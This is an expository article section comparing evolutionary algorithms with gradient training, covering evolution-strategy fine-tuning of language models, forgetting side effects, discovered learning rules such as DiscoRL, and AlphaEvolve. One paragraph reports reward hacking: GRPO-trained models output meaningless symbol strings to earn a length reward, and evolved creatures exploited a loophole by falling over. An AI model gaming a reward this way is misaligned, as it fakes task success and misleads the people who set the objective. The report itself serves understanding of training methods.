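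Their results also list earlier Atari scores for HyperNEAT, the developmental encoding described above. HyperNEAT scored 2,260 on Frostbite, where A3C scored 180 and the evolution strategy 370, but only 2.8 on Breakout, where A3C scored 552. A short genome that generates regular wiring can suit some games well, but these scores come from separate studies in which the methods used different amounts of computation.

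Later that year, Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues showed in *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017) that even a simple genetic algorithm, which does not estimate a gradient, could evolve a network with more than four million weights. The algorithm performed well on Atari games and learned to make a simulated humanoid walk. They also combined large networks with novelty search to solve a deceptive problem on which reward-maximising methods failed.

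Both papers showed that evolution could compete on tasks that were difficult for gradient methods at the time, but these tasks were unusually favourable to evolution. When a program learns from rewards, nobody can tell it the correct action at each step, so gradient methods also have to rely on noisy trial and error. In image recognition and text prediction, every training example has a correct answer, so gradient methods can calculate exact slopes and have a much larger advantage over evolution.

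### Fine-tuning language models

The recent comparisons concern fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further for a particular purpose. All the models had learned language and some arithmetic through gradient training on enormous amounts of text before evolution adjusted what they had learned.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, the two main gradient methods for training language models on rewards. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and makes the better answers more likely. They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 107 from 4, 7 and 25 as 4 × 25 + 7. They allowed each method the same number of attempts at training puzzles.

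The evolution strategy outperformed the gradient methods with all seven models. On average, it raised accuracy by 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO. It raised the largest Qwen model's accuracy from 31 to 67 per cent, while the gradient methods raised it to at most 55.

Evolution's advantage looked less clear after a group at Berkeley repeated the comparison. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same evolutionary program with a different implementation of GRPO, and tested two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons. The earlier study also tested both models, so the Countdown scores from the two studies can be compared directly.

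| Model | Study | Best GRPO score | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

GRPO's score for the Qwen model differs by more than 40 points between the two studies, far more than the two methods' scores differ within either one. Qiu and colleagues had searched for good GRPO settings for each model, but evidently GRPO could do much better, at least under Abdi and colleagues' test conditions. Evolution's win in the first study may therefore be due more to the version of GRPO used there than to evolution itself. Abdi and colleagues describe the two methods as within three or four points of each other, which is fair for most of their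 tests but not for Llama on Countdown, where the gap is 22 points.

Mutating a large table of weights normally requires a random number for every entry. Sarkar and colleagues instead built each mutation by multiplying two narrow tables of random numbers, which sped up training about a hundredfold for models with billions of weights. They then fine-tuned RWKV, a recurrent language model, and compared evolution with GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. On the same hardware and in the same time, a version with 1.5 billion weights reached 35 per cent on Countdown with evolution and 23 per cent with GRPO. With a 14-billion-weight version, evolution raised the score on a difficult mathematics competition, AIME 2025, from 7 to 33 per cent. GRPO needed too much memory to run on that version.

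The choice of RWKV helped evolution here. The model needs little memory for each text it generates, so one processor could test 1,024 answers at once under evolution but only 64 under GRPO. When Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models, which are transformers, the two methods performed about equally well.

#### Side effects

Abdi and colleagues also checked whether the Qwen model kept its old abilities while it learned Countdown. They used HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most sensible ending for a short passage. Its score stayed steady under GRPO but eventually fell by about 10 per cent under evolution, and the decline continued long after the model had stopped getting better at Countdown.

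The useless movement described above probably explains this. Evolution moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did, while GRPO left about 95 per cent of them almost unchanged. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found that the distance a model drifts under evolution is within a few per cent of that of a random walk. A change in the weights that makes no difference to number puzzles may still affect how well the model understands a story.

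Evolution did better in another test, in which Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for keeping its answers close to the length of a short correct answer. When there was little or no penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which earned a high reward. Models trained by evolution never did this, and they stayed closer to their original behaviour for a given reward. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution rewards groups of similar networks, so a trick that works only for one exact set of weights does badly under mutation. This explanation is sensible, but a loophole that works just as well for similar networks would survive, as it did with the tall creatures that evolved to fall over, which did not need exact weights.

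#### A language model without gradients

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch without gradients. It was a recurrent network that stored all its weights as whole numbers between −127 and 127, which makes backpropagation difficult. They trained it to predict text one character at a time, using a population of up to 1,048,576 mutated copies.

The test measured how many bits of information the model still lacked about each character, so lower was better. The evolved model scored 3.40, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of similar size trained by plain gradient descent on the same amount of data per step. The largest evolutionary run needed about 180 times as many processor hours. The transformer was also weaker than it could have been, because developers normally use more effective variants of gradient descent. Both scores are poor. In 1951, the mathematician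 Claude Shannon estimated that a good predictor of English lacks only about one bit per letter.

The result shows that evolution can train a recurrent language model from random weights, which few people would have expected ten years earlier. It is also the best available measure of the resources this takes, and a factor of 180 for a very small model is a bad sign for a large one.

### Searching for learning algorithms

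In these contests, people designed both the networks and their training methods. Some researchers have instead used search to find a learning algorithm, although Byrnes thought people would almost certainly write the algorithm themselves.

In 2020, Esteban Real and three colleagues at Google used evolution to produce whole learning algorithms, in a project called AutoML-Zero. Each genome was a short program with one part to set up a memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. Evolution started with empty programs, and mutations inserted, deleted or altered basic mathematical operations. It discovered two-layer neural networks that learned by backpropagation, then went on to find better programs for small image-recognition tasks. As with the evolved plasticity rules, researchers already knew much of what evolution found, including several techniques used in the better programs,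 such as averaging the weights from different stages of training.

DeepMind has searched for learning rules that use rewards. Oh, Hessel and colleagues described an early one in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020). They found it using toy environments, but it also worked to some extent on Atari games. It included its own substitute for a value function, the estimate of future reward that most human-designed methods rely on.

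Its successor, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, explain how the search worked:

1. A neural network, the meta-network, holds the learning rule. At the start its weights are random, so the rule is useless.
2. Many agents play different games, and each one learns by the rule that the meta-network supplies.
3. The program measures how well the agents perform and calculates how a small change to the rule would have affected their performance.
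4. It changes the meta-network accordingly and repeats the process.

The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody specified, and the rule determines what they should predict. Some of these predictions turned out to be about large upcoming rewards.

The search for the first version of the rule used 57 Atari games, and the search for the second added two more varied collections of environments. According to Oh and colleagues, DiscoRL matches or beats the best existing rules on several difficult tests, including games not used in the search. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), a later study of the second version, also describes it as matching or surpassing human-designed rules on three sets of games.

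DiscoRL uses a population, but its agents do not reproduce. The third step calculates a gradient through the learning process itself, so the method is gradient training applied to a learning rule. Byrnes calculated that a search would get only a few bits from each candidate's lifetime. *GREMLIN* (2026), which reports a smaller search of the same kind, puts DiscoRL's experience at about 600 million steps per Atari game, with agents that lived for 20 to 200 million steps. That is 3 to 30 lifetimes per game, or at most about 1,700 in all. Evolution could have learned very little from so few final scores, while a gradient shows how to adjust every weight in the rule.

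### Evolution with a language model as the mutator

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps the evolutionary loop but replaces random mutation with changes written by a language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system maintains a population of computer programs, each a possible solution to a problem. The language model reads some of the better programs and writes altered versions. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores each new program.

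AlphaEvolve also has ways to preserve variety, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). It can divide the population into islands that evolve separately. It can also use an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each kind, so that short programs do not compete with long ones.

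A random change to a program usually breaks it, but a language model trained on a great deal of code can propose changes with a reasonable chance of working. This largely avoids the inefficiency of random mutation in large search spaces. Engineers and mathematicians have used the method widely. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication among its applications. Other groups have built similar systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

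AlphaEvolve has also produced learning algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, a summary of DeepMind research, reports that AlphaEvolve found VAD-CFR, a new method for games in which players hide information from each other, as in poker. VAD-CFR outperformed the leading human-designed methods.

People still do a lot of work in these searches. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They were writing a fitness function, and they could not get it right at the first attempt even for a well-defined mathematical problem.

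| System | What it searches | What people supply | Is it evolutionary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Short learning programs | Basic operations, the three-part layout, tasks and a score | Yes, with random mutations |
| DiscoRL | A learning rule stored in a neural network | Games, the design of the agents and the gradient method | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Computer programs | A description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator | Yes, with mutations from a language model |

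These searches refute the claim that people always design learning algorithms. DiscoRL and VAD-CFR are new, and both compete with rules that experts had refined for years. But the claim still describes fairly well how developers build today's leading systems, since people designed backpropagation, PPO and GRPO. People also chose what form a rule could take in these searches and which problems it had to solve. AlphaEvolve's new ideas come from a language model, which is itself a product of human design and gradient training.

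A weaker form of Byrnes's wider argument still holds, because although the search produced most of DiscoRL's learning rule, engineers designed everything around it.

### Evolved networks beside today's leading systems

None of the evolved brain-like networks described so far comes close to the general ability of a leading language model. HyperNEAT's largest network finds the bigger of two squares, and the evolved spiking networks drive a small car. Leading language models write programs, answer questions on almost any subject and, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Giving both the same test would be pointless, because a network that evolved to steer a car cannot read a question.

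The gap is not a fair measure of the two methods, because the amounts of computation differ so much. Training Grok 4 took about 100 billion times as many operations as the brains in the largest of Bejjani and colleagues' simulated worlds performed in total. An evolutionary experiment on that scale might produce far more impressive results. However, companies increased their spending on gradient training because each increase produced better models, and nobody has had a comparable reason to spend more on evolving networks.

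Direct design still works best where people know the exact procedure. A short program can sort a list perfectly, so there is no reason to evolve or train a network to do it. Hand-written programs have not come close to language models at open-ended conversation or general problem-solving, where nobody knows the procedure. On present performance, gradient training is well ahead as a route to general ability, and evolution is most useful for improving particular parts of systems that people have built by other means.

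### Where evolution keeps an advantage

Evolution is most useful when there is no gradient to follow. Backpropagation has no usable slopes for spikes or other all-or-nothing choices, such as which part of an image to look at. In other cases, the problem is the training goal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training a model to judge whether it knows an answer. The score depends on how the model's answer fits with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. Ordinary gradient training works on one example at a time, so the researchers used an evolution strategy, which needs only the final score.

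Evolution also has an advantage when rewards are delayed. If a game is scored only after a program has made 1,000 moves, a gradient method has to work out which moves affected the result. Salimans and colleagues show that the variance, or noise, of a simple gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of moves. An evolution strategy makes one random change before the game starts and scores the whole game, so the number of moves doesn't add noise in this way. Gradient methods can reduce the problem by giving less weight to distant rewards or by learning to predict them, but both can introduce errors when actions have long-lasting effects.

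Evolution is also easy to run across many computers. If all the computers use the same random-number seeds, each can reconstruct every other computer's mutations and needs to send only its score, a single number. In gradient training, each computer usually has to send a number for every weight.

In architecture search, the choice between two kinds of layer has no natural gradient, so an evolutionary algorithm can choose the design while gradient descent trains the weights. In 2018, Real and colleagues at Google compared this combination with a search based on reinforcement learning, and evolution found good image-recognition designs sooner on the same hardware. Other researchers have made the choice of wiring continuous so that gradient descent can handle it too, which can remove evolution's advantage and greatly reduce the computation.

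Evolution is likewise only one of several ways to train spiking networks in simulation. The case for using it is stronger on a physical neuromorphic chip that can run a network but cannot carry errors backwards through it. An evolutionary algorithm can load each candidate onto the chip, score its performance and choose settings that suit that particular chip and any flaws it has.
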